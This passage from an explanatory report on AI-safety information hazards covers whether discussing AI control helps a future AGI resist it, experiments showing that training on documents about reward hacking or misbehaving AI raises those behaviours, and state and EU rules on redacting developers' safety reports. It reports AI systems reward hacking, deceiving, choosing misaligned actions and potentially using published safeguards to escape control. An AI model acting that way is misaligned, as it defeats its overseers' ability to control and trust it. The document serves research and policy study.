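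Another drawback of silence is that the policy is meant for people who worry about the control problem. If they all stopped talking, they would leave the public discussion of AGI to people who don't worry about it. Voters and legislators would hear less about the danger just as companies were deciding whether to build the system. An AGI that read the remaining discussion would also find fewer careful people in it, and might think less of humanity as a result.

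The policy would also leave decisions about control to a small number of insiders, so Kokotajlo's objection to secret AGI training applies here too. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he once thought the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to reach AGI first, but came to think that even they would be tempted to abuse their position in the confusion. He now recommends a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can watch and criticise the people making the decisions. Outside scientists would do alignment research on the latest models and look for holes in the safety case, but terrorists would not have access to the models' weights.

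Kokotajlo and Stenseke disagree most sharply over the safety case, which has to explain why a company believes it can control its system. Stenseke's first argument is a reason to hide that information. Managed access would partly satisfy both of them. A few dozen outside scientists could read the full safety case under an agreement that kept it off the internet, and so out of ordinary training data. But the public would then have to trust those scientists, and Kokotajlo wants the public to be able to judge the decision-makers directly.

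Developers could also leave discussions of control out of their models' training data, so that people could keep discussing the subject. This would be less effective against a system that can search the internet.

Stenseke asked LessWrong's readers to respond to his arguments, and the forum already contained a good deal of relevant experience. Beren's complaint about uncorrected mistakes at Conjecture applies at least as much to control research, because a company may become overconfident in a safeguard that no outsider has tried to criticise.

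### Alignment research, and what people can safely discuss

Control is meant to keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are bad, while alignment is meant to give it good goals. Stenseke says his arguments probably extend to alignment research, though perhaps less directly. In his LessWrong post he calls this "perhaps more disconcerting", understandably, since it would put most of the field's published work under suspicion.

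The connection to alignment research is less direct because that research does harm in this way only if it fails. A system that has the goals people intended has no reason to use the research against them. If the research fails, a misaligned system may know a great deal about how people tried to shape its goals and how they judge whether they succeeded. The argument from suspicion is harder to apply, because an AGI might see alignment research as an attempt to manipulate it or as something closer to bringing up a child.

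Stenseke notes that his arguments are related to self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that AI systems misbehave partly because their training text describes AI systems as misbehaving. (The next section covers experiments on this.) The mechanisms are different, however. The AGI Stenseke imagines already has goals, and it reads about control and reasons about what to do. In self-fulfilling misalignment, the text helps produce the system's goals or habits, and the system need not reason about anything. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the other, although both would give researchers a reason to care about what they leave on the internet.

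The paper ends with recommendations on what people can safely talk about whether or not they adopt the policy. The premises suggest a test for any particular subject, which is whether an AGI could use the discussion to resist control and whether the discussion would make people look like a threat. Several important subjects seem to pass:

- whether anyone should build AGI, and who should decide
- what companies owe the public in the way of audits and reports
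- how people and AI systems might live together on good terms
- whether to talk about the control problem at all, discussed in general terms

Even these are not perfectly safe, since a superintelligence might see a proposal to ban AGI as a threat. But the proposal would give it no technical help, and a democracy could hardly pass such a law without discussing it. The test is most restrictive about the details of safeguards that a developer uses or plans to use, which companies already have ordinary security reasons to protect.

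### Two attempts to keep an idea quiet

A policy of silence also has to work in practice, and the best-known attempt to suppress an idea about superintelligence failed. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument, based on unusual ideas in decision theory, that a future superintelligence might have a reason to punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. The argument implied that reading the post put people in danger, because those who had never thought about such a system had nothing to fear. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, replied angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years.

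The idea became famous as *Roko's basilisk*, after the mythical reptile that kills with a look. A 2014 Slate article called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and many people who had never visited LessWrong knew it as the idea the site had tried to ban. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought the argument was correct. He had objected because the poster believed the idea would harm readers and published it anyway, and he worried that a better version might exist. By then many outsiders believed that LessWrong's members took the basilisk seriously, and for years the ban had prevented members from explaining on the site why most of them didn't.

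This is a clear example of how suppression can create an attention hazard, as with *Spycatcher*. Deleting something already public, with visible alarm, can spread it much further than leaving it alone. The case doesn't show that silence would have failed if Roko had never posted. The basilisk was also unusually easy to pass on because it was short, frightening and supposedly dangerous to hear. Few people would retell a technical paper on AI control in casual conversation. The case also differs from Stenseke's in who would suffer, because the basilisk was supposed to harm the reader, while the danger he describes would fall on everyone.

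By some accounts, researchers who study *suffering risks* (risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened so far) have done better, keeping some of their threat models private without attracting attention. Such restraint would make sense, because a detailed account of how someone could cause extreme suffering might interest a sadist or a blackmailer.

The field's publications support at most a limited version of this claim. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, discusses conflict and threats between advanced AI systems at length. Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) describes for a general audience the main ways suffering on this scale might come about. So the broad threat models are public, and anything these researchers have withheld must be more specific. The claim that they have successfully withheld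 such material is best treated as hearsay.

Even if one of these groups said plainly that it keeps some work private, outsiders couldn't tell whether that work was dangerous, whether anyone else had reached the same conclusions, or whether the secrecy had protected anybody. Publishing a cryptographic hash, as Anthropic did for software flaws, wouldn't help either unless the group later released the file. A trusted outsider who had read the work could say more about these questions.

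The two episodes also don't show how often secrecy works, because people usually hear about a suppressed idea only when the suppression fails, as it did with the basilisk. A list of famous cases will therefore make secrecy look less effective than it is, while people who favor secrecy can always claim successes that nobody can count.

If the accounts are true, the suffering-risk case would show that a small group with shared values can keep quiet about details it has never published. Secrecy is much harder for the control problem, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about it for general readers long before Stenseke's paper, and researchers at many companies and universities now work on AI safety. Researchers could still withhold new work, especially the details of one developer's safeguards, but it is too late to keep a future AGI from learning that people thought about how to control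 it.

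## Threat models as training data: does describing misbehaviour cause it?

The AGI in Stenseke's argument reads about control methods and plans how to get around them. Published risk models might also do harm even if the AI does no planning. Language models learn by imitating text, and a good deal of that text describes AI systems that lie, cheat or seize power. If a model gets its idea of how an AI behaves from such descriptions, writing about a danger could help cause it.

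### How public writing reaches a model

After pretraining, many developers add *midtraining*, a shorter stage in which the model still predicts text but the developer picks the material more carefully. *Post-training* comes last and uses rewards and examples of good answers to turn the model into an assistant.

Models learn from writing about AI risk mainly during pretraining, along with other text from the public internet. After pretraining, a model can continue a text in almost any voice, including a novelist's, an angry customer's or an AI assistant's. Post-training makes it favour the assistant's voice, but no developer can supply examples for every situation. In a situation the examples don't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

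Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that AI systems misbehave partly because their training data describes AI misbehaving. If so, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to that data should improve their behaviour.

### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describes an experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues that Anthropic published in January 2025. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A mild example is a model writing a glowing product review that leaves out the product's known faults.

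The team used Claude to write two sets of fictional documents. One set (about 150 million tokens) said that Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and the other (about 92 million tokens) said that it never does. Both discussed reward hacking in the abstract, with no demonstrations. The team trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks meant to elicit cheating.

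In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. A Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models, showed the same pattern. The models' written reasoning changed more. After training on the documents about a cheating Claude, the largest model reasoned about how to maximise its reward in 7.3% of cases, up from 0.5%. The effect on behaviour is a little surprising, because a model could easily learn to repeat "Claude reward hacks" without ever doing it. One of the five models showed no increase in reward hacking, and the team could not explain why.

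The team then applied several kinds of realistic post-training. Each removed most or all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception. Some milder effects remained but were weaker, and a few of those were small enough to be due to chance.

In a further test, the team took models that showed almost no reward-seeking after post-training and put them in an exercise that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Post-training may therefore have hidden the tendency without removing it.

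The experiment also exaggerated the conditions of ordinary training. The documents named the model, and it was trained on them three times, all together at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat the results as preliminary and saw no immediate safety concern for models at the time.

### Models trained from scratch

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary conditions. The team trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only what the text contained about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus fictional documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

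The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. They drew 2,671 from articles and similar sources about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, and wrote the fictional documents to match those questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

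| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, because the team removed real text and the model improved. The third row is much weaker evidence. Billions of extra tokens about misbehaviour raised the score by six points on the questions they matched and did not raise it on the others. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so 51% could reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave. The examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the documents had not covered.

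All four models went through the same post-training. When the team also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaviour also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to plenty of it. But when they added such documents only late in training, some of the extra misbehaviour remained after post-training.

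These models were small and far behind the best commercial ones, and the team had the budget for only one training run of each kind. A model that picks the right answer from two options may still act differently when given a real task. The post-training also left out the long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that leading developers now use.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026 by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, filled that last gap. They made three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of Tice's fictional documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then got the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning,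 but no safety training, which could have obscured the result.

On Tice's questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps between them were smaller than between Tice's models and all three scored much better. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In five of seven tests based on conversation, documents about good and bad AI led to similar behaviour. In one of the other two, the copy that had read about bad AI behaved better. On tests where the models carried out tasks with some independence, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

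Both copies of the model trained on Tice's documents did at least as well in conversation as the copy trained on neither kind. The team tentatively suggests that documents of either kind make alignment a more prominent idea for the model, so it learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training. If that is right, a paper describing a new kind of misbehaviour could do about as much good as a story about a well-behaved robot. But the team warned that such documents might only make a model better at recognising tests, in which case its good scores would be weaker evidence of good behaviour.

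### Why the two results differ

The two studies' results agree where they used the same questions but differ on how far the effect spreads, partly because Tice's team did not try realistic tests, which its small models could not have handled.

The amount of text probably explains less than it seems to. Tice's models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of fictional documents, roughly 16 times OpenAI's 340 million. But Tice's team got most of the same benefit by adding only 500 million tokens near the end of training. OpenAI's total was not far short of that, though a larger model might need more.

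Post-training is a more likely cause. Tice's team taught its models with example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of training directly. Its models assigned crews to voyages for an invented shipping business, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. This reading made a model 34% more likely to follow the charter after example-based training, but 8% more likely after reinforcement learning.

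They also showed how easily later examples can override earlier training. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of the job in which the fair choice was also the cheap one. When the two later conflicted, the model made the fair choice 90% of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, that rate fell to 13%.

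This result suggests that a modest amount of later training can outweigh a large amount of earlier training on text. That should reassure people who worry about what they publish, but it also suggests that stories about good behaviour may not protect a model from the effects of a flawed reward. However, the experiment used an artificial game, and the team ran most versions only once.

The retrained model could still recite the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money. So post-training can change a model's behaviour without changing the information it can recall or how it describes itself. Post-training would therefore do little against the system Stenseke imagines, which deliberately uses published knowledge.

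### Anthropic's explanation for its own models

Anthropic has since reported evidence that pretraining matters in commercial models too. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this was largely because post-training had failed to remove something the models had already learned, rather than because it had encouraged the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversation, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own using software tools. Without relevant training, the model apparently treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

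The team then trained models on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. On one test, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about the situation tested. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but the experiments differed in ways that could matter. Anthropic's documents described a specific character and explained its choices, and the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, which does nothing to reinforce a good character. Geodesic Research points out that Anthropic did not test its method against reinforcement learning that pushes a model towards misbehaviour, or publish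 enough detail for others to repeat the work. Geodesic now calls its own approach "not a one-size-fits-all solution".

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and they showed that better stories helped. But they did not train a Claude without the bad stories to see whether the problem went away, and a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. The press blamed fiction more firmly than this evidence supports, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). If science fiction is the main cause, what safety researchers publish matters less.

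### How much text would it take?

The larger of Hu's two sets held about 150 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 37,000 posts of 3,000 words each. Most of the change in behaviour had appeared by about 59 million tokens, or nearly 15,000 posts. Some was visible at the team's first measurement, after roughly 14 million tokens, or 3,600 posts. A single group of authors is unlikely to write that much about one threat model, though people across the internet might if it were famous.

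Tice's figures suggest that one 3,000-word post, or about 4,000 tokens, raises a model's misalignment score by roughly one to four millionths of a percentage point, if every post contributes equally. Removing about 46.5 billion tokens of text, the equivalent of 11.6 million posts, lowered the score by 14 percentage points, or about a millionth of a point per post. Training a model on extra documents about misbehaviour, the equivalent of 1.4 million posts, raised its score by six points, or about four millionths of a point per post.

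A scenario as widely discussed as *AI 2027* has a larger effect because other people write about it. If it led to 10,000 more posts of the same length, the total effect would be 0.01 to 0.04 points before post-training, which would probably reduce it.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that all text has the same effect. Tice's team found that documents affected a pretrained model more when they came late in training. More importantly, the team's test measured a general inclination to misbehave, to which one more pessimistic essay adds almost nothing. A post that describes a new way to misbehave might teach the model something that no other text contains, and a few copies might be enough, even if the model's general inclinations stay the same. None of these experiments tested whether models learn new ways to misbehave from so few copies.

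### A proposal to keep some threat models private

Soon after Hu and colleagues published, one forum essayist considered whether people should stop discussing new threat models on the public internet. Anyone who thought of a new way for AI to cause harm would tell only the people who could prevent it.

The essayist did not go that far, and thought most threat modelling could probably stay public. The essayist proposed keeping a threat model private if nobody had discussed it publicly before, if it was far from obvious (for instance, if only a specialist would recognise it), or if it would be especially horrific in practice. The essayist argued against going further because Hu's team had needed a vast amount of text, post-training had removed most of the effect, and documents about an honest Claude had made models better. Secrecy would also keep the latest threat models from researchers outside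 the main organisations and deprive everyone of the corrections that public discussion provides.

Secrecy would achieve little if the important threat models were already public. The essayist doubted that they were, because people can describe threats more realistically as powerful AI gets closer. Someone writing about biological risks twenty years ago could not have discussed many of today's most dangerous technologies.

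Novelty is the most useful of the three conditions, because withholding an idea can only keep it out of the training data if it isn't there already. But it is also the hardest for an author to judge. Beren found at Conjecture that supposedly dangerous new ideas had often been in the literature for years. Authors would avoid some of these mistakes by searching the literature carefully before deciding whether to publish.

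Severity alone is a weaker reason to withhold. A terrible outcome that novelists and journalists have described for decades will be in the training data whatever one researcher does. Severity matters more when the threat is also novel, because even a small chance of teaching a model something catastrophic could then outweigh the benefit of a public post. Many of these cases would also call for restraint because a human attacker might learn from the post.

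The essayist suggested in passing that publication might be safe once a senior person at each leading laboratory knew to train against the threat. This would be coordinated disclosure, with AI developers in the place of software maintainers. It would work less well than it does for software, because a new developer might later train a model on the published text without having heard the warning, and because Hu's cheating exercise suggests that a tendency can return after post-training seems to have removed it.

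### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

Some readers of *AI 2027* accused its authors of helping to cause the disaster they described. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training influences a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. Claude acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, although most robots in fiction are nothing like that. The group expects post-training to matter even more as developers devote a growing share of their computing power to it, but admits to having no formal argument linking that share to a model's values.

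The group also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of text about good and bad AI, and thinks any harm is much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about the future. The arithmetic above supports this for general discussion of AI risk. If the concern proved serious, the group would want developers to clean their training data, since nobody could get the whole world to stay silent. It adds that a superintelligence whose behaviour depended on stray details of its pretraining would already be a failure of alignment, and that researchers should aim for methods that set a system's values reliably.

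Kutasov's findings partly undermine the argument about post-training. Pretraining may have little influence on average but still determine what a model does in situations that post-training didn't cover, as a reader also argued in a comment on the reply. A powerful system's mistakes could also be most serious in unfamiliar situations, because nobody will have tested it there.

The group conceded in a footnote that if its scenario proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the character in it more than with the Terminator. An expert the group consulted worried more about documents that describe a specific real model, as Hu's did, because a later version might take them to be about itself. As a simple precaution, writers can give the AI in a scenario an invented name, as *AI 2027* does. Researchers who report on how a real model behaved can't do this, because readers need to know which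 model it was.

### Filtering the data or adding to it

Developers can leave accounts of AI misbehaviour out of their training data even if everyone else keeps publishing them. This needs the cooperation of a few dozen companies at most, whereas a policy of silence fails if a single writer disagrees. After the essay on private threat models appeared, a programmer who works on the software behind several AI safety forums offered to look into letting authors restrict posts to logged-in readers, which would keep out some web scrapers.

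Filtering helped in Tice's experiment, but the filter was a crude keyword search that removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, much of it presumably harmless. Adding examples of good behaviour helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Those examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A model trained without any text about misbehaviour may not recognise that choice when it comes up. Developers who want AI to help with safety research will also need models with knowledge of misbehaviour.

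Tice and colleagues would still filter some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor their models. This fits the earlier distinction between a general danger and the details of a particular safeguard. Filtering is most useful for those details, because a model can behave well without knowing them and little text contains them.

Harmful examples can also enter during post-training, where a narrow flaw in the data sometimes makes a model behave badly in general. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to predict such failures by having an AI read the dataset before training. Removing the examples the AI flagged usually improved scores on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. The same gap between multiple-choice questions and realistic behaviour appeared in OpenAI's study, so a filter that improves multiple-choice scores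 may do little in practice.

Adding text is currently the more promising approach, and leading developers have begun to use it. Tice's team found that it lowered average scores on general ability tests by a few percentage points. Anthropic has proposed a midtraining stage of documents that explain how and why a model should behave as its developer intends. Young of Geodesic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents where AI systems misbehave in a specially marked mode and behave well otherwise. This largely confined the model's misbehaviour to that mode.

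All of these remedies depend on developers, and outsiders usually can't see what a company removed from its training data or added to it. An author deciding whether to publish a new threat model therefore can't count on developers to filter it out. She can label the page clearly to make it easier to filter, and she can describe how a well-behaved system would act in the same situation, which would also be useful to human readers.

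## Redacted safety reports: what developers may withhold and who checks

Outsiders also struggle to see what a developer's safety staff have found. Until 2025, companies mostly decided for themselves how much of their risk assessments to publish. California and New York have since made some publication compulsory, and the European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice. All three let developers withhold passages. A developer might black out a paragraph because it would help someone make a weapon or because it would help a competitor, and the redaction looks the same to the reader either way.

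### California's rules on redaction

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law reproduced by AGORA, covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its main duties fall on companies that develop these models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or escaping control. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

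A developer may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not name an official who is entitled to read that text, though the state attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

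A developer can avoid explaining a redaction by leaving the material out of the document. The law asks for summaries of risk assessments, and any summary omits most of its source. A company that writes "we tested the model's knowledge of virology and found the risk acceptable" has redacted nothing and has nothing to justify, while a company that publishes ten detailed pages with two paragraphs blacked out must give reasons, even though it has told readers far more. ZwillGen, a law firm, advised developers to avoid excessive redaction because it could make their disclosures less useful, but vague writing can also make them less useful, with less risk of a complaint. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable.

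Some information never reaches the public. Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and this internal use can be dangerous too. A committee analysis from the California Assembly shows that legislators removed risk assessments of internal use from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

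The 10²⁶ threshold may matter more than the redaction rules. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer calculations than that to train. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. If Anthropic did too, the law did not require a transparency report for most of those models. Anthropic publishes reports anyway, but a company that preferred not to could stay under the limit by training efficiently. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

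### New York dropped a right to see the full text

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year storage requirement.

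The *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an online summary of the act's earlier version, reports that New York's attorney general and homeland security division could ask for a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The amended act contains no such right, so it no longer guarantees anyone outside the developer access to the unredacted text. It does create an office within the Department of Financial Services, which may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If the office chose to do so, the state could regain some of the access it gave up.

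Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that New York and California require as identical, but the wording differs slightly. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's omits that phrase. This could make it a little harder for developers to avoid redactions in New York by being vague.

### Europe shows the regulator nearly everything

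The European arrangement gives the regulator much more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They give the unredacted text of their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting or updating it.

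The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of part of the same code, also requires a company to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The only redactions allowed are those that national security laws require. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The full report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection prevents the company from choosing only the answers that make its model look safe.

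The Model Report also covers developments that could change the risks, such as new ways to improve models or more efficient designs. MIRI and Conjecture tried to keep this kind of information from rival developers. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect it when it is held by the AI Office, but a leak could be very damaging because the office would hold such details from several companies.

The public gets only a summary of the framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards if published, along with sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to explain what they removed. European readers may therefore see less than Californians, but they know that a public body has seen the rest.

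How much this helps depends on whether the AI Office can use what it receives. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting recommended that the office's AI safety unit grow to 100 people, even though they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules. They worried that the existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the leading companies.

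### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has taken a third approach in SB 315, a 2026 law that relies on private auditors. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they follow their own frameworks. Akerman, a law firm, points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify this.

According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published, but may impose security and confidentiality conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must have proven competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

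Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the attorney general and the state's emergency agency also get a redacted copy, so the developer redacts the report before even the attorney general reads it. The grounds for redaction, which DLA Piper (2026) quotes, match California's. The auditor must assess whether the developer complied with its framework, the quality of its internal controls, and any conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster's list of the report's required contents doesn't include an opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

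| Rules | Grounds for withholding | Duty to explain | Who is entitled to the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as the need for secrecy allows | Nobody named; the developer keeps it for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Nobody named; the developer keeps it for five years |
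| Illinois, SB 315 audit report | The same | The same | The auditor; the developer keeps it while the model is in use and for five years after |
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Only what national security laws require | Not specified | The AI Office |
| EU Code, public summary | Effective safeguards, sensitive commercial information | None | Not applicable |

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the code also requires signatories to keep separate technical documentation on each model for at least ten years after the model's release.

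### What a reader needs to judge a test

A reader can learn very little from a report even when nothing in it is redacted. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 45% of the questions on a virology test correctly. This is alarming if experts score 22% on it, but much less so if they score 70%. It also matters whether the model's safeguards were switched on. If they made the model refuse half the questions, it answered 90% of the rest correctly, and a criminal who got around the safeguards might get similar accuracy on the whole test.

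McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed a reporting standard called STREAM to make sure that reports include such facts. They began with tests of chemical and biological capabilities, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers to fill in. STREAM covers six subjects:

- the ability the test measures, the threat model it relates to, and the score that would cause concern
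- the number and type of questions, how the testers marked them, and how they checked the answer key
- which version of the model they tested, with what safeguards, and how hard they tried to get its best performance
- the model's scores, with the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty
- how people did on the same test, and who those people were
- what the developer concluded, and what results would have changed its mind

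The item on human performance is easy to underrate. A reader who saw the scores in the earlier study of novices but didn't know how little time the experts had might have concluded that language models made beginners better than specialists.

Very little of this is hazardous. The number of questions and the grader's qualifications, for example, would not help a poisoner. The sample questions are the main exception, since a good question about making a pathogen may reveal which step is difficult. Under STREAM, developers may leave out details that are too dangerous to publish, but should acknowledge the omission. They could also show the details to vetted readers, as IBBIS does with the rewritten toxins.

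STREAM is voluntary, and a developer could follow it fully while reporting a badly designed test, but the report would give outsiders enough information to see that the test was bad. California's law encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice in their transparency reports. The EU code requires signatories to describe how they ran and scored each test, how they got the model's best performance and how its results compared with people's, so the AI Office should receive much of what STREAM would make public. Since companies will have to prepare this material for the regulator, publishing the harmless parts would take little extra work.

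### What governments should share with one another

Governments that hold confidential test results have to decide whom to tell. Several countries now have an AI safety institute like the UK's AISI, and these institutes have formed an international network. The British and American institutes have the closest contact with the leading companies. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed rules for what those two should share with the others.

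Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, writes that if the institutes share standards and methods, they avoid duplicating work and companies don't face different expectations in every country. She then asks whether a given piece of information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

Information that raises neither concern should go to the whole network by default. This includes testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute, and software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform. The institutes should normally keep the most sensitive information from the network, though they might share it with a single trusted ally. Thurnherr includes here access to unreleased models, companies' proprietary data and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. The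 institutes would judge everything else case by case, including unfinished research, forecasts of future capabilities and detailed testing methods. She warns that even a forecast could do harm, because a criminal who learns that a model will be good at something dangerous has more reason to steal it.

She thinks the institutes should withhold a model's test results before its release, because competitors could learn from them what is coming. After the release, the institutes can consider sharing the results. This kind of secrecy can be temporary, as it can be for software flaws.

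Companies give institutes much of this information voluntarily and may stop if an institute shares it too freely, which could leave every institute knowing less. Thurnherr expects the balance between sharing and confidentiality to change if governments gain more power to compel disclosure. California and New York already make some reports compulsory. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and state officials may forward the reports to the federal government after strongly considering the risks. New York requires reports within 72 hours and lets its new office pass them to other government bodies.

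### Whether readers can tell safety from commercial secrecy

All three American laws list public safety and trade secrets together as permitted grounds for redaction. A critic could object that this lets a company cite public safety to hide an embarrassing or commercially valuable finding, and that readers cannot tell when this happens.

The duty to justify redactions partly answers this, but the laws don't clearly require a separate reason for each gap. A developer might try to comply with one sentence saying that it removed material to protect trade secrets and public safety. The US Freedom of Information Act is stricter with government agencies, which normally have to mark at each deletion the exemption they are relying on. Legislators could ask the same of AI developers. The two concerns can be assessed separately, as Thurnherr does in her framework by rating the risk to companies' trust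 apart from the risk to security. However, her second category combines two different interests, a country's lead in AI and protection from attackers.

Labels would not settle every case, because a passage can be sensitive for both security and commercial reasons. A description of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model would help an attacker, and the testing may also have taken the company months of expensive work.

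When METR investigated Anthropic's research, as described in the section on OpenAI's measurements, Anthropic redacted some of the findings because they could help other AI developers advance. This reason is commercial, because Anthropic would lose part of its lead, but it is also the safety reason that MIRI and Conjecture gave for their own secrecy. To be fully accurate, a label on these redactions would have to name both reasons.

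Defenders of redaction can reply that the public doesn't need to see everything if an independent reviewer has. In this case the reviewer did help, because readers learned that the missing findings had strongly influenced METR's conclusions. An ordinary black bar would not have shown whether the findings mattered. But an important finding isn't necessarily too dangerous to publish, and readers still had to take Anthropic's word on whether these were. If the redacted material included Anthropic's pretraining losses, as one commentator guessed, Anthropic was able to publish much of it soon afterwards.

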